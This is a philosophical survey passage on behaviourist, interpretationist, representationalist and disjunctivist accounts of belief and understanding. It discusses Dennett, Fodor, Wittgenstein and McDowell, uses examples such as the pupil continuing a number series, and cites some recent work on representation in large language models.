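*Davidson on Turing (2005)* objects that Davidson went wrong about Turing because he took our concepts of objects to consist in causal relations to them. His demand for causal contact is more plausible for "rain" than for "prime number", since prime numbers don't cause anyone to say anything. A typed conversation seems a good way to find out whether someone can continue 2, 4, 6, 8. Davidson could reply that people understand number words partly through counting apples and coins, so even talk about arithmetic depends on contact with things. But he would still have to explain why the contact must be in the past. A machine built yesterday might respond to rain exactly as Kurt does and be disposed to go on doing so, yet Davidson would deny that it meant anything yet. A behaviourist would see no reason to treat the machine differently from Kurt.

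### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett reached a similar view by asking how we predict what things will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know of a thing's material state. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains cogs or a chip. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One of Dennett's examples, from 1981, begins with a woman answering the telephone. From her side of the conversation, we learn that her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. We can predict what will happen as follows:

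1. We treat the husband as a rational agent.
2. We work out what he ought to believe. He has heard that they need wine, and he presumably knows where to buy it and how to get home.
3. We work out what he ought to want, such as a pleasant dinner and a safe journey.
4. We ask what someone with those beliefs and desires would do. He will stop at a shop, and within the hour two people will get out of a car in the drive, one of them carrying a bottle.

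Dennett imagined a Martian who makes the same prediction by calculating the movements of particles. The Martian would be astonished that anyone could make the prediction so easily, and would have missed a regularity that holds whatever the make of car or the route home.

Predictions from the intentional stance are often rough. In chess, Dennett says, they can usually rule out only about ninety per cent of an opponent's legal moves. Physical predictions are more reliable, but the calculations are usually too hard to carry out. We know that a person will duck if we throw a brick at him, even if we can't trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

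### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that the stance helps us predict because the pattern is there, not because it is a convenient fiction. He illustrated this with small pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. A computer then reversed some of the dots at random, from 1 per cent in the clearest picture to 50 per cent in the worst.

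To send a picture exactly, someone can list all 900 dots, using one bit for each, or send the rule and the dots that break it. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no description shorter than itself.

Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so in the clearest picture, where about nine dots are wrong, naming them costs only 90 bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, it would cost 2,250 bits, far more than listing the whole picture. A cleverer code does better. If a fraction *q* of the dots are wrong, Claude Shannon's information theory puts the lowest average cost at −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits per dot. For 900 dots, this gives:

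| Dots reversed | Bits needed to say which |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

The rule adds a little to each total. At 25 per cent noise there is still a saving, and most people can see the bars. At 50 per cent there is no saving, and Dennett says that knowing how he made the picture is not enough reason to insist that the bars are there.

His other example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly, and nothing on it is hidden. Yet some groups of cells move across the grid, and people have shown how to build a general-purpose computer from them. Such a computer might occupy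 about 10¹³ cells and need a screen three kilometres across. Suppose it is playing chess against itself. We could predict its next move by following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by looking for White's best move. The second method could fail, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of work.

Every cell of the grid is visible, but an observer who knows only the rule for the cells would not notice the chess. If minds are like this, a person could see everything a body does and still miss the mind, even though it isn't hidden.

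### Schwitzgebel on experience and half-beliefs

We have reasons to care what people believe besides predicting what they do. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, extended Ryle's dispositional account to include how things seem to the believer. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he argues that to believe something is to match well enough the cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he will tend to go there when he wants one (a behavioural disposition), feel surprised if he finds none (a phenomenal one), and conclude that there is beer in the house (a cognitive one). No single disposition is necessary. Joe may keep quiet about the beer because he is stingy, and this doesn't count against his believing that it is there.

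Like Ryle, Schwitzgebel escapes the circle of belief and desire because he isn't trying to define belief in non-mental terms.

Schwitzgebel's account works best for people who half believe something. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, readily says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, yet she is afraid when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she admits to her therapist that he smokes. It would be misleading to call Geraldine 60 per cent confident, because she is sure on some occasions that he smokes and on others that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel says that once we have described all of her dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes.

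Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts Schwitzgebel's view with "deep" accounts, which identify belief with whatever causes the surface pattern. A defender of such an account could say that Geraldine has two conflicting inner states and that circumstances determine which one guides her. Her case shows that we can describe her usefully without this explanation, but it does not refute it.

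### Whether minds depend on observers

Robinson Crusoe had beliefs before Friday arrived, although nobody was there to interpret him. If interpretationists meant that a mind exists only when someone interprets it, his case would refute them. Their view would also lead to a regress, since each interpreter would need another interpreter to have a mind.

Dennett's test for real patterns provides a reply. The bars are in the pictures whether or not anyone looks, and would still be there if we translated the dots into a code in which no human could see them. People can also lose money by betting on patterns that aren't there. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling astrology to others, but never by betting on it. Likewise, Crusoe's conduct could have supported successful predictions even though no one was making any.

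But Dennett does leave observers some choice. He imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and that both predict her behaviour very well over the years. They differ in what they dismiss as noise. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. In Dennett's view, there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her beliefs, and people may choose between the two patterns on practical grounds.

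This goes well beyond Davidson's comparison with thermometers, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings always give the same prediction about whether water will freeze. Dennett argues only that such a case is possible. He gives no real example of a person with two equally good interpretations that differ on something so important, and two such interpretations should be harder to find the longer we watch someone. Still, whether Ella intended to kill herself seems to be a fact about Ella, and it is uncomfortable to make it depend even partly on Brown and Jones.

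### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

We can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. In 1979 John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, ascribed beliefs to thermostats. The philosopher John Searle replied the following year that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that implies otherwise refutes itself.

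We gain nothing by adopting the intentional stance towards a thermostat, because "It switches the heating on below 20 degrees" is as brief as the story about beliefs and predicts just as well, whereas we would gain a great deal with the husband on the telephone. Dennett also pointed out that very little ties a simple thermostat to the temperature of a room, since much the same device, with a different sensor, could control the level of water in a tank. If we gave the thermostat more ways of detecting cold and responding to it, such as ordering fuel, it would fit fewer situations, and it would become more reasonable to say that it had beliefs about the house. Dennett accepted that there is no sharp point at which belief begins.

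Davidson could exclude the thermostat more firmly than Dennett, because he thought only a creature with the concept of objective truth can have beliefs. But he also thought this concept depends on language, so he had to exclude dogs and babies too. Most people will probably find Dennett's blurred boundary easier to accept.

### How far the inside counts

None of these philosophers thinks that people could do without brains. Davidson held that reasons cause actions and that each mental event is also a physical event. But an event counts as the belief that it is raining because of how it fits with the person's other attitudes, surroundings and past, so a brain scan could not settle what Kurt means by "regnet".

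Dennett compares statements about belief to indirect measurements of the brain's complicated dispositions to produce behaviour. He does not expect to find a separate item in the head for each belief. He made one set of pictures by drawing black bars with an exact rule and then spoiling them, and another by starting with blurred bands and repeatedly sharpening the contrast. The two sets look much alike. Someone who examined the edges closely could tell them apart, but "five black bars" describes both well. Similarly, a discovery about the brain can correct a prediction about what someone will do, but people whose brains work differently may share a belief. Block's lookup table, discussed in a later section, challenges this point.

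In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel says views like Davidson's and Dennett's allow even a solid piece of balsa wood to have beliefs, if it would always act and react as a believer does. He thinks such a thing is imaginable but presumably not physically possible. On his own, stricter view, a creature without conscious experience could be at best a borderline believer. But he agrees that its neural wiring does not matter in itself. Suppose Trina and Jordan both find plaid dungarees hideous, and would say, do and feel the same things about them, although their brains work in completely different ways. If we reserved "believes" for Trina, we would soon need another word for what she and Jordan share, and that word would be more useful.

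However, we sometimes care what produced an answer, as with the attentive pupil who hears 12 whispered and writes it down just before he would have worked it out. Dennett denies that his view leaves beliefs with no causal role. He holds that a reliable pattern in conduct is a causal power, which we can test by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. A sign saying "Free Lunch" draws more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York can read it. But the test doesn't clearly show what produced the pupil's answer, because he would have written 12 without the whisper and might have written it without understanding the series.

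## The representationalist view that understanding is an inner state

Representationalists can easily explain the case of the pupil who wrote 12 because his friend whispered it. They say his understanding of the series is an inner state that usually produces his answers but did not produce this one.

Mentalism holds that inner mental states cause behaviour. Descartes's dualism adds that they are states of an immaterial soul. Many philosophers in the mid-twentieth century thought that anyone who accepted the first view must also accept the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* credits Fodor, the best-known defender of representationalism, with helping to separate them. A mentalist can therefore agree with Ryle that there is no immaterial "ghost in the machine" and still hold that behaviour has inner mental causes.

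### Chomsky against Skinner

In his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner tried to explain speech as he had explained rats' lever-pressing, by present stimuli and a history of rewards. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, argued that the word "stimulus" loses its meaning outside the laboratory. The rat's stimulus is a light, which the experimenter can switch on before the rat responds. One of Skinner's human examples is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", supposedly because subtle properties of the picture control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the same person might have said "Tilted", "Hanging too low", "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner would have to say that a different property controlled each remark, but, as Chomsky wrote, "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response." Since this kind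 of explanation would fit any remark, it doesn't explain why the person made this one.

Skinner's account of listeners had a similar problem. He explained why a man looks around when he hears someone say "fox" by saying that doing so had led to seeing foxes in the past, and that the man was interested in seeing one now. Chomsky replied that someone who has never seen a fox, and doesn't want to, may look around too. Practice might explain why a student answers "Paris" when he hears "capital of France", but it doesn't explain how he makes a sensible guess the first time someone asks him about the chief target of the German blitzkrieg.

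Chomsky expected that predicting what a complex organism will do would require knowing about its internal structure as well as its surroundings. His main example was grammar. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" looks just like "Marking papers can be a nuisance", but if we take out "can be", the first becomes "Struggling artists *are* a nuisance" and the second becomes "Marking papers *is* a nuisance". English speakers get this right with sentences they have never met before. To explain this, Chomsky proposed that each of us has "somehow and in some form internalized" a grammar that generates the sentences of our language.

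The complaint about stimuli does not apply to Ryle, who never claimed that a person's surroundings control what he says. Grammar is a harder case for him, but Chomsky conceded that a grammar only describes a speaker's ability in the abstract, and Ryle could have accepted it as a description of what English speakers know how to do. Chomsky also claimed that the grammar is a component in producing speech, though he admitted that we can only infer this from what people say. The inference is reasonable if nothing else explains how people cope with new sentences, and Skinner's theory did not explain it.

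### Functionalism

If there are inner mental states, we need to explain what makes one a belief and another a desire. Functionalists say it is the state's causal role, as we saw in Lewis's definition of Ruth's belief about the rain.

A ticket machine illustrates the idea. It sells two-pound tickets, accepts only one-pound coins, and has two states:

- In state A, a coin puts the machine into state B, and nothing comes out.
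- In state B, a coin makes the machine issue a ticket and puts it back into state A.

Suppose a coin moves a ticket machine from state A to state B, and a second coin then produces a ticket. We can't predict what the machine will do from the coin alone, because that also depends on the machine's state. State B is defined by its role in this process, so an engineer could build it out of cogs or chips. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain and belief are also defined by their roles. On his view, creatures with very different brains, or no brains, could share a mental state if something in each of them played the same role.

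A behaviourist could describe this machine well enough by saying what it would do after one coin or two. The functionalist adds that something in the machine accounts for the difference, and that inner states can affect one another before they produce any behaviour. The same is true of the pupil's understanding, which helps produce the number he writes but may also make him expect a number and feel surprised when the teacher writes another.

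People can disagree about how much of the inner workings to count as part of the role. A pupil who adds two and a pupil who reads the answer off a stored list are in the same state if the role is only to take in a number and give the next one, but in different states if the role includes the steps in between. Block's example of a lookup machine, discussed in a later section, depends on this difference.

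### The language of thought

State B isn't clearly about anything, whereas the pupil's belief is about numbers. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor proposed that beliefs involve something like sentences in the brain. Philosophers call the language of these sentences *Mentalese*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, it has words with meanings, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they are put together. Nobody hears Mentalese or sees it written down. Fodor's account of belief, slightly simplified, is:

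X believes that *p* if and only if X has a mental representation that means that *p* and plays the role of a belief.

Functionalism is supposed to explain what it is for an inner state S to play the role of a belief, for example by feeding into inferences and combining with desires to cause action. If the same S played the role of a desire, X would want *p* to be true. This leaves open how S comes to mean that *p*.

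Fodor thought that thinking is a causal process in which some of these sentences produce others. Suppose that someone believes that it is raining and that the shops are shut, and infers that it is raining. If the belief has the form "P and Q", a mechanism can make the inference by finding the "and" and copying whatever comes before it. The same mechanism works for any other pair of beliefs joined in the same way. It responds only to the shapes of the symbols, but it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. This is the great attraction of the theory, since it suggests how a physical object could reason without containing a smaller person who does the reasoning. (Searle's Chinese room, discussed in a later section, is an attack on the idea that working with shapes in this way is enough for understanding.)

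Dennett objected with the example of a programmer who told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet no part of the program meant anything like "get the queen out early". Fodor answered that a system need not represent every rule it conforms to. The program represented positions on the board, and its tendency to move the queen was built into how it processed them. He required an explicit representation only where consulting it helps cause what happens.

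That seems a good reply, but it makes the theory less helpful about our pupil. He may have a Mentalese sentence meaning that each number is two greater than the last, or his schooling may just have set him up to go from one number to the next. In the second case his understanding is still inside him, but it isn't a sentence about the series.

### What productivity and systematicity show

Fodor's best-known argument for Mentalese, the argument from *productivity*, starts from the range of thoughts people can have. We can understand "Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter", and also "Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter's daughter", and so on with no obvious end. A brain has limited room, so it can't store every such thought separately. But it could produce any number of them from a small stock of symbols, using combination rules that can apply to their own results.

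An obvious doubt is whether anyone really has an unlimited ability, since we all give up eventually. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which defeats most readers after only two embeddings. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), answered with a line in the style of "The House That Jack Built", about a dog that chased the cat that ate the rat that lived in the house. It has more layers, and small children enjoy it. They also noted that people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that their memory was at fault and not their knowledge of the language. Still, they didn't want to rest their case on an ability that nobody fully displays, and so they put more weight on *systematicity*:

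1. People who can understand the sentence "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Nobody has met an English speaker who could manage only one of them.
2. To understand a sentence, a person must be able to have the thought it expresses. So anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
3. If each thought were a single unstructured item in the head, this would be a coincidence. A person might have one item and lack the other.
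4. If both thoughts are built from the same parts, standing for John, Mary and loving, anyone who has the parts for one has the parts for the other.
5. So thoughts probably have parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted the ordinary way of learning a language with learning English from an enormous phrase book. A tourist could learn from the book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary is like the phrase book, because someone can know the word "cat" and have no idea what a deciduous conifer is. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also prepared to bet that animals think systematically. They thought it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger.

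Their target was *connectionism*, which models the mind as a network of simple units that excite or inhibit each other. They accepted that somebody could build a network that was systematic. But somebody could just as easily build one that represented John loving Mary and was unable to represent the reverse, so connectionism alone didn't explain why people are never like that. In reply, Paul Smolensky and others designed networks in which the parts of a thought are spread over the activity of many units. No unit or group of units stands for John wherever he turns up, but the network can still recover John from the pattern and make use of him. (Recent work on representations in neural networks comes up in a later section.)

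Maps are systematic too. Anyone who can draw a map with the church north of the pub can draw one with the pub north of the church. But a map is a poor way to represent the thought that if the church is shut, either the pub or the school will be open, because maps cannot show "if" or "or". Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, define the hypothesis as a thesis about the structure of mental representations. Systematicity partly supports this thesis, because it gives us reason to think that whatever goes on in our heads when we think has parts we can reuse in other thoughts, but it does not show that those parts form sentences.

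An interpretationist can also question whether systematicity needs explaining. Andy Clark argued in 1991 that it follows from the way we ascribe thoughts. On this view, we wouldn't credit a person with the thought that John loves Mary if he had no idea what it would be for Mary to love John. He would count as having some cruder thought, or none. Clark may well be right about when we use the word "thought", but people do meet those conditions, and something in them must make this possible. A behaviourist can accept this and still say that Fodor has described the machinery behind our understanding without saying what understanding is. To answer the behaviourist, the representationalist has to show that parts of the machinery really stand for John and Mary.

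### How an inner state comes to be about something

On the simplest *causal* account, a state is about whatever regularly causes it. Smoke is a sign of fire because fires cause smoke. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses this example to explain *mutual information*, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is whether there is smoke and Y is whether there is fire, then:

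*I*(X, Y) = *H*(X) − *H*(X | Y)

Here *H*(X) is our average uncertainty about whether there is smoke, and *H*(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether there is a fire. Suppose a valley has a fire on half of all evenings, and smoke rises on nine in ten evenings with a fire and one in ten without. Then *H*(X) is 1 bit and *H*(X | Y) is about 0.47 bits, so the smoke and the fire carry about 0.53 bits of information about each other.

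This can't be all there is to meaning, because it works in both directions. We can learn exactly as much about the smoke from the fire as about the fire from the smoke, but we wouldn't say that the fire is about the smoke. The formula also doesn't allow for mistakes, and beliefs can be false. Smoke without a fire makes smoke a less reliable sign, but it isn't a mistake. If a girl sees a fox at dusk and takes it for a cat, the fox has caused the inner state that cats usually cause in her. A causal theorist who says that the state is about whatever causes it must say that it is about both cats and foxes at dusk, and that she was right.

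Fodor's solution was that foxes cause the state only because cats do. If cats stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but cats would still cause it if foxes didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts his theory among the best developed and says it faces serious problems that nobody knows how to solve.

*Teleological* accounts try to make room for error by asking what a state is for. A frog flicks out its tongue at a passing fly, and does the same when an experimenter rolls a small dark pellet past it. We may want to say that a state in the frog's brain means "fly", and that the frog mistook the pellet for one. A teleological theorist can say this because the state helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, and frogs have it today for that reason. Like a heart, the state has a function that it can fail to perform.

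But the flies that frogs' ancestors ate were also food, and also small, dark and moving. Natural selection would have favoured the same frogs whichever of these the state was about. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the main teleological theories, holds that it is about frog food. Karen Neander thinks it is about small, dark, moving things, in which case the frog was right about the pellet. Fodor objected that evolutionary history can't settle the question if all the descriptions fit the same flies. Another difficulty is that natural selection did not prepare anyone to think about carburettors, so the theory has to explain such thoughts by what happened while the person was learning.

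A third approach is *structural*. According to structural accounts, some brain states represent things the way a map does. A map represents a town because the distances between marks on the paper correspond to the distances between streets. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place it knows, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs through these connections while the rat stays still, and so finds the shortest way to its goal.

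Correspondence alone is not enough for representation, because correspondences are everywhere. An ingenious person could match the cracks in a ceiling to the streets of a town. Most structural theorists therefore add that the creature must *use* the correspondence, and that its success must depend on how good the match is. This requirement rules out the ceiling and explains why, in Yetman's example, a map of Toronto represents streets and not the ink supplies at the factory that printed it, although it carries information about both. But it depends on what counts as success, and so needs an account of what the creature is trying to do. That account is easier to give for a hungry rat than for somebody idly wondering whether there are infinitely many primes.

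On each of these accounts, what a state represents depends partly on something outside the head, whether that is what has caused the state, what it did for the creature's ancestors, or which streets it matches. Fodor's early view was that a person's Mentalese word for cats could have stood for another species if she had dealt with that species instead. A surgeon who knew everything about her neurons and nothing about her past might not be able to tell which animal she was thinking of. Davidson also thought that the meaning of a word depends on what speakers have encountered, so representationalists are closer to him than they may seem. Unlike him, they expect to find particular items in the head that carry these meanings and cause what people do.

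Wittgenstein's argument against a private language is less of a threat to Mentalese, the proposed language of thought, than it looks. The argument is about a language whose words stand for sensations that only the speaker can know, whereas Mentalese is supposed to have words for things anybody can see, such as cats and whales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reports that some philosophers regarded the argument for several decades as a devastating refutation of mental languages.

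If a symbol in the pupil's brain moves his hand, it does so because of its physical properties at that moment, but its meaning depends partly on things that happened years ago. It isn't obvious, then, that the meaning makes any difference to what he writes. Representationalists hoped to explain how understanding causes action, and they still have to show that the symbol's meaning, and not just its physical properties, plays a part in causing it.

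### The regress of interpretations

A walker who follows his map carefully but holds it upside down will get lost, even though the same map would have got him home if he had held it the right way up. Nothing printed on it can ensure that he uses it properly. Even if an instruction in the corner said "hold this way up", he would have to know how to follow that too.

Wittgenstein thought the same is true of anything that might come to mind when we understand a word. Suppose someone hears "cube" and a drawing of a cube comes to mind. He then points to a triangular prism and calls it a cube. Wittgenstein argued that even if this use of the word seems not to fit the picture, we can easily imagine a method of projection, a rule for matching drawings to solid objects, on which it does. The person might have the method in mind too, perhaps as a diagram with lines running from the drawing to the object,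 but he could also apply that diagram in more than one way. Any further items we added would be like the formula, which was no use to a pupil who didn't know what to do with it. Two people could have all the same things in mind and still use the word differently, and Wittgenstein thought we would then say that it meant something different to each of them.

McGinn's *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* presents the argument as a dilemma that John McDowell finds in Wittgenstein. If understanding a rule always means interpreting it, every interpretation needs another, and nobody ever understands anything definite. We could try to avoid this by saying that a meaning, unlike a drawing or a signpost, needs no interpretation because it fixes its own use in advance, like a set of rails. But this only names what we wanted to explain. McDowell responds by denying that understanding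 is always interpretation, as the next section discusses.

Fodor's theory seems to lead to a similar regress. If understanding the English word "cat" means having a Mentalese word for cats, we can ask what it is to understand the Mentalese word. If the answer is having a word for cats in some further language, the same question arises about that word, and so on without end.

### Mechanisms that don't interpret

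Representationalists usually reply that nobody interprets Mentalese. We think in it without reading it or thinking about what its words mean. A pocket calculator adds when someone presses the plus key, without first looking up "plus". Similarly, the mechanism that goes from "P and Q" to "P" just copies what comes before the "and". Wittgenstein's examples concern things a person has consciously in mind, so it makes sense to ask what he takes them to mean, but that question doesn't arise for a state that operates in him without his noticing it.

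This reply is effective against the objection that inner representations always need an inner reader. It also fits Ryle's point that a chess player must do some things intelligently without first consulting a maxim. Fodor could agree and add that a mechanism inside the player does those things.

However, a follower of Wittgenstein will ask what makes the mechanism's results *correct*. The pupil who writes 1000, 1004, 1008 presumably has a mechanism in him too, and it worked without interpreting anything. A calculator that adds two up to 1000 and four after that may be broken, or it may be a perfectly good one that somebody built for a different purpose. We can predict what it will display from its circuits, but we have to know what it is for before we can say whether the display is wrong. Saul Kripke argued along these lines in 1982. Someone who knew my dispositions could predict how I *will*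 answer a sum, but what I mean by "plus" is supposed to settle how I *should* answer it. If my dispositions decided what I meant, whatever I was disposed to say would be right, and I could never make a mistake in arithmetic.

McGinn describes one way to restore the standard, which is to count as correct whatever answer most members of the community are inclined to give. McDowell thinks this destroys the idea of a correct answer. If one person's reactions don't amount to following a rule, it is hard to see why similar reactions from many people should.

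Representationalists can look to the teleological account instead. A heart that stops is failing to perform its function, even though it still obeys the laws of physics. Likewise, if the pupil's mechanism has the function of adding two, it is going wrong when it produces 1004. The mechanism presumably got this function from his lessons, since evolution can't have had much to do with it. But if none of his exercises went past 1000, then "add two" and "add two up to 1000 and four after that" both fit everything his teacher rewarded or corrected, just as "fly" and "small dark moving thing" both fit everything the frog's ancestors ate.

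A representationalist can reply that a mechanism that changes at 1000 must contain something that makes it change. Two pupils who are repeatedly adding 2 might therefore already differ inside, even if they have agreed on every sum so far. If neuroscientists could find the difference, they would know in advance which pupil was going to write 1004 after 1000. To say that this answer was wrong, they would also need to know what the teacher meant or what the mechanism was for.

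## McDowell's view that meaning lies in the behaviour itself

A bystander in Wittgenstein's classroom would normally know what the teacher meant by telling the pupil to add two, because he would have heard her say it. He wouldn't have to examine her brain or work out her meaning from the sounds she made. John McDowell, a South African philosopher who taught at Oxford and later in Pittsburgh, thinks this everyday description is correct. He thinks people can often perceive what someone means or feels in what that person says and does. In his view, it is a mistake to start from physical events such as movements and sounds, as Hempel did when he tried to define the mind in terms of them, and as many representationalists do when they say we infer the mind from them.

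McDowell set out much of his case in "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge" (1982), which is about how we know that other people are in pain or some other inner state. He argued for a similar view of speech in several papers against the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett.

### Why defeasible evidence is not enough

Wittgenstein called behaviour a criterion of mind and not a symptom, and many of his readers took this as a new answer to the sceptic about other minds. Wright (1984), in *Second thoughts about criteria*, lists the features they usually gave to criteria. On their reading, groaning is necessarily good evidence of pain and helps to fix what "pain" means. It is public, and it is usually one criterion among several. Someone who recognises it can know that another person is in pain, and no sceptic can undermine this knowledge. Yet the evidence is *defeasible*, meaning that further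 information could always show that the claim that the person is in pain wasn't justified. Wright questions whether a notion with all these features is coherent.

Suppose a footballer, Adam, goes down after a tackle, groans and clutches his shin. The referee, standing over him, correctly judges that he is in pain. Later Ben goes down, groans and clutches his shin in just the same way, but he is unhurt and wants a free kick. The referee judges that Ben is in pain too, but would change his mind if he then saw Ben wink at a team-mate.

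McDowell argued that if this is the only kind of evidence the referee ever has, he doesn't know that Adam is in pain either:

1. Both players satisfy the criteria for being in pain, and the referee observes that they do.
2. Only Adam is in pain. So what the referee observes in Adam's case can be present without pain, and the pain itself is out of his reach.
3. He has no other way of finding out. A scientist might rely on a theory that links groans with pain, but the defenders of criteria say that the link belongs to the meaning of "pain" and isn't a theory.
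4. So, for all the referee knows, Adam may not be in pain.
5. Someone in that position does not know that Adam is in pain.

Defenders of criteria said the referee could know it. McDowell thought it "straightforwardly incoherent" to suppose that a person could know something by being in such a position.

One could reply that the referee does know that Adam is in pain, because his evidence is good and the pain is real. McDowell answered that the two cases would then differ only in something the referee has no access to, and it is hard to see how that could let him know about one player but not the other. A lottery example makes this answer more persuasive. Someone who holds one of a million tickets has excellent evidence that it will lose, and it almost certainly will, but most people would say she doesn't know this before the draw.

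Some philosophers would still reject McDowell's step. They hold that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't tell how reliable the process is. If they are right, a referee who is seldom fooled can know that Adam is in pain even without observing anything that rules out faking.

Wikforss, in *Direct Knowledge and Other Minds*, thinks the trouble with criteria is that they are supposed to be both defeasible and linked by definition to what they indicate. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, so the link between sunburn and the sun never fails. Red skin can have other causes, but nobody would say that its link to the sun holds by definition. Groaning is linked to pain in the way that red skin is linked to the sun. She agrees with McDowell in rejecting criteria of this kind, but points out that this doesn't show that we observe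 other people's pains. We might instead infer them, as Pargetter thought, because they explain what we observe. She also argues against that view.

### The feigned groan

People came to think of criteria as defeasible because of cases like Ben's. He seems to satisfy the criteria for being in pain without being in pain, so satisfying them can't guarantee that someone is in pain. McDowell pointed out that we can instead say Ben only makes it *look* as if he satisfies the criteria, just as a forged banknote only looks as if it meets the standard for legal tender.

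McDowell found support in a remark by Wittgenstein about rain. Sensations of wet and cold can deceive us, for instance if a neighbour has left a sprinkler on, but the false appearance is still an appearance *of rain*. McDowell took this to mean that we understand the false appearance through the true one, in which we feel the rain itself.

Most of us are inclined to think otherwise. If the referee can't tell the two groans apart, it seems that they must give him the same evidence, and that he was merely lucky to be right about Adam. McDowell called this supposed shared evidence the *highest common factor*. Here it would be something like a certain sound together with a hand pressed to a shin, and this would be all the referee ever gets from anybody. He would have to take Adam's pain on trust, as an extra fact.

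Philosophers call McDowell's alternative *disjunctivism*, because it takes the form "either this or that". When it appears to the referee that a player is in pain, there are two possibilities:

- The player is in pain and is expressing it, and the referee perceives that he is in pain.
- It merely appears to the referee that the player is in pain.

With Ben, the referee has only an appearance, but according to McDowell, it doesn't follow that he has only an appearance with Adam. McDowell can accept that the two groans may sound exactly alike. He rejects step 2 because he denies that, in Adam's case, the referee has only what the groans have in common to go on.

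### Whether the referee can tell which case he is in

A critic will object that this doesn't help the referee, who still can't tell whether he is seeing a player in pain or one who only appears to be.

However, the referee's failure to tell that Ben is faking doesn't alone show that he can't tell that Adam is in pain. Similarly, a very drunk man may be sure that he is sober, but this doesn't mean that a sober woman can't know that she is sober. In later work McDowell compared our ability to know things by perception with the ability to score free throws in basketball. Even the best players sometimes miss, but this doesn't make their successful shots any less successful. Likewise, the referee recognised Adam's pain, even though his ability to recognise pain is fallible.

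Dennis (2014), in *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge*, argues that McDowell has misunderstood fallibility. The sceptic starts from the premise that genuine and illusory experiences are indistinguishable, and infers that even the genuine ones guarantee nothing. McDowell tries to block the inference without rejecting the premise. Dennis thinks McDowell must either deny that the experiences are indistinguishable or give up the claim that some of them support our beliefs in a way that no further information could overturn.

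McDowell can accept that Adam and Ben are "indistinguishable" if this means only that the referee could listen to Ben all afternoon without catching him out. But he has to reject it if it means that the referee has nothing better to go on with Adam than with Ben, since this is the claim he was arguing against.

The critic is still right about the practical problem. If someone asks the referee how he knows, he will say of both players, "I could see that he was in pain", and McDowell's account would not help him penalise Ben. McDowell didn't offer it for that purpose. He wrote in *Mind and World* (1994) that he was trying to see "how it might be intellectually respectable to ignore" sceptical questions.

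### Human beings and human bodies

The highest common factor seems compelling partly because of how sceptics describe what we see. We would ordinarily say that Adam is groaning and holding his shin. A sceptic about other minds says that a human body is giving out a sound while one of its hands presses against one of its legs, and asks how we know that this body has a mind. McDowell objected that this description replaces the human *being* with a human *body*. He drew on John W. Cook's "Human Beings" (1969), which traced both this kind of scepticism and behaviourism to Descartes's idea that we see only other people's bodies. The sceptic worries that there may be nothing more to people than that, and the behaviourist tries to explain them by their bodies alone.

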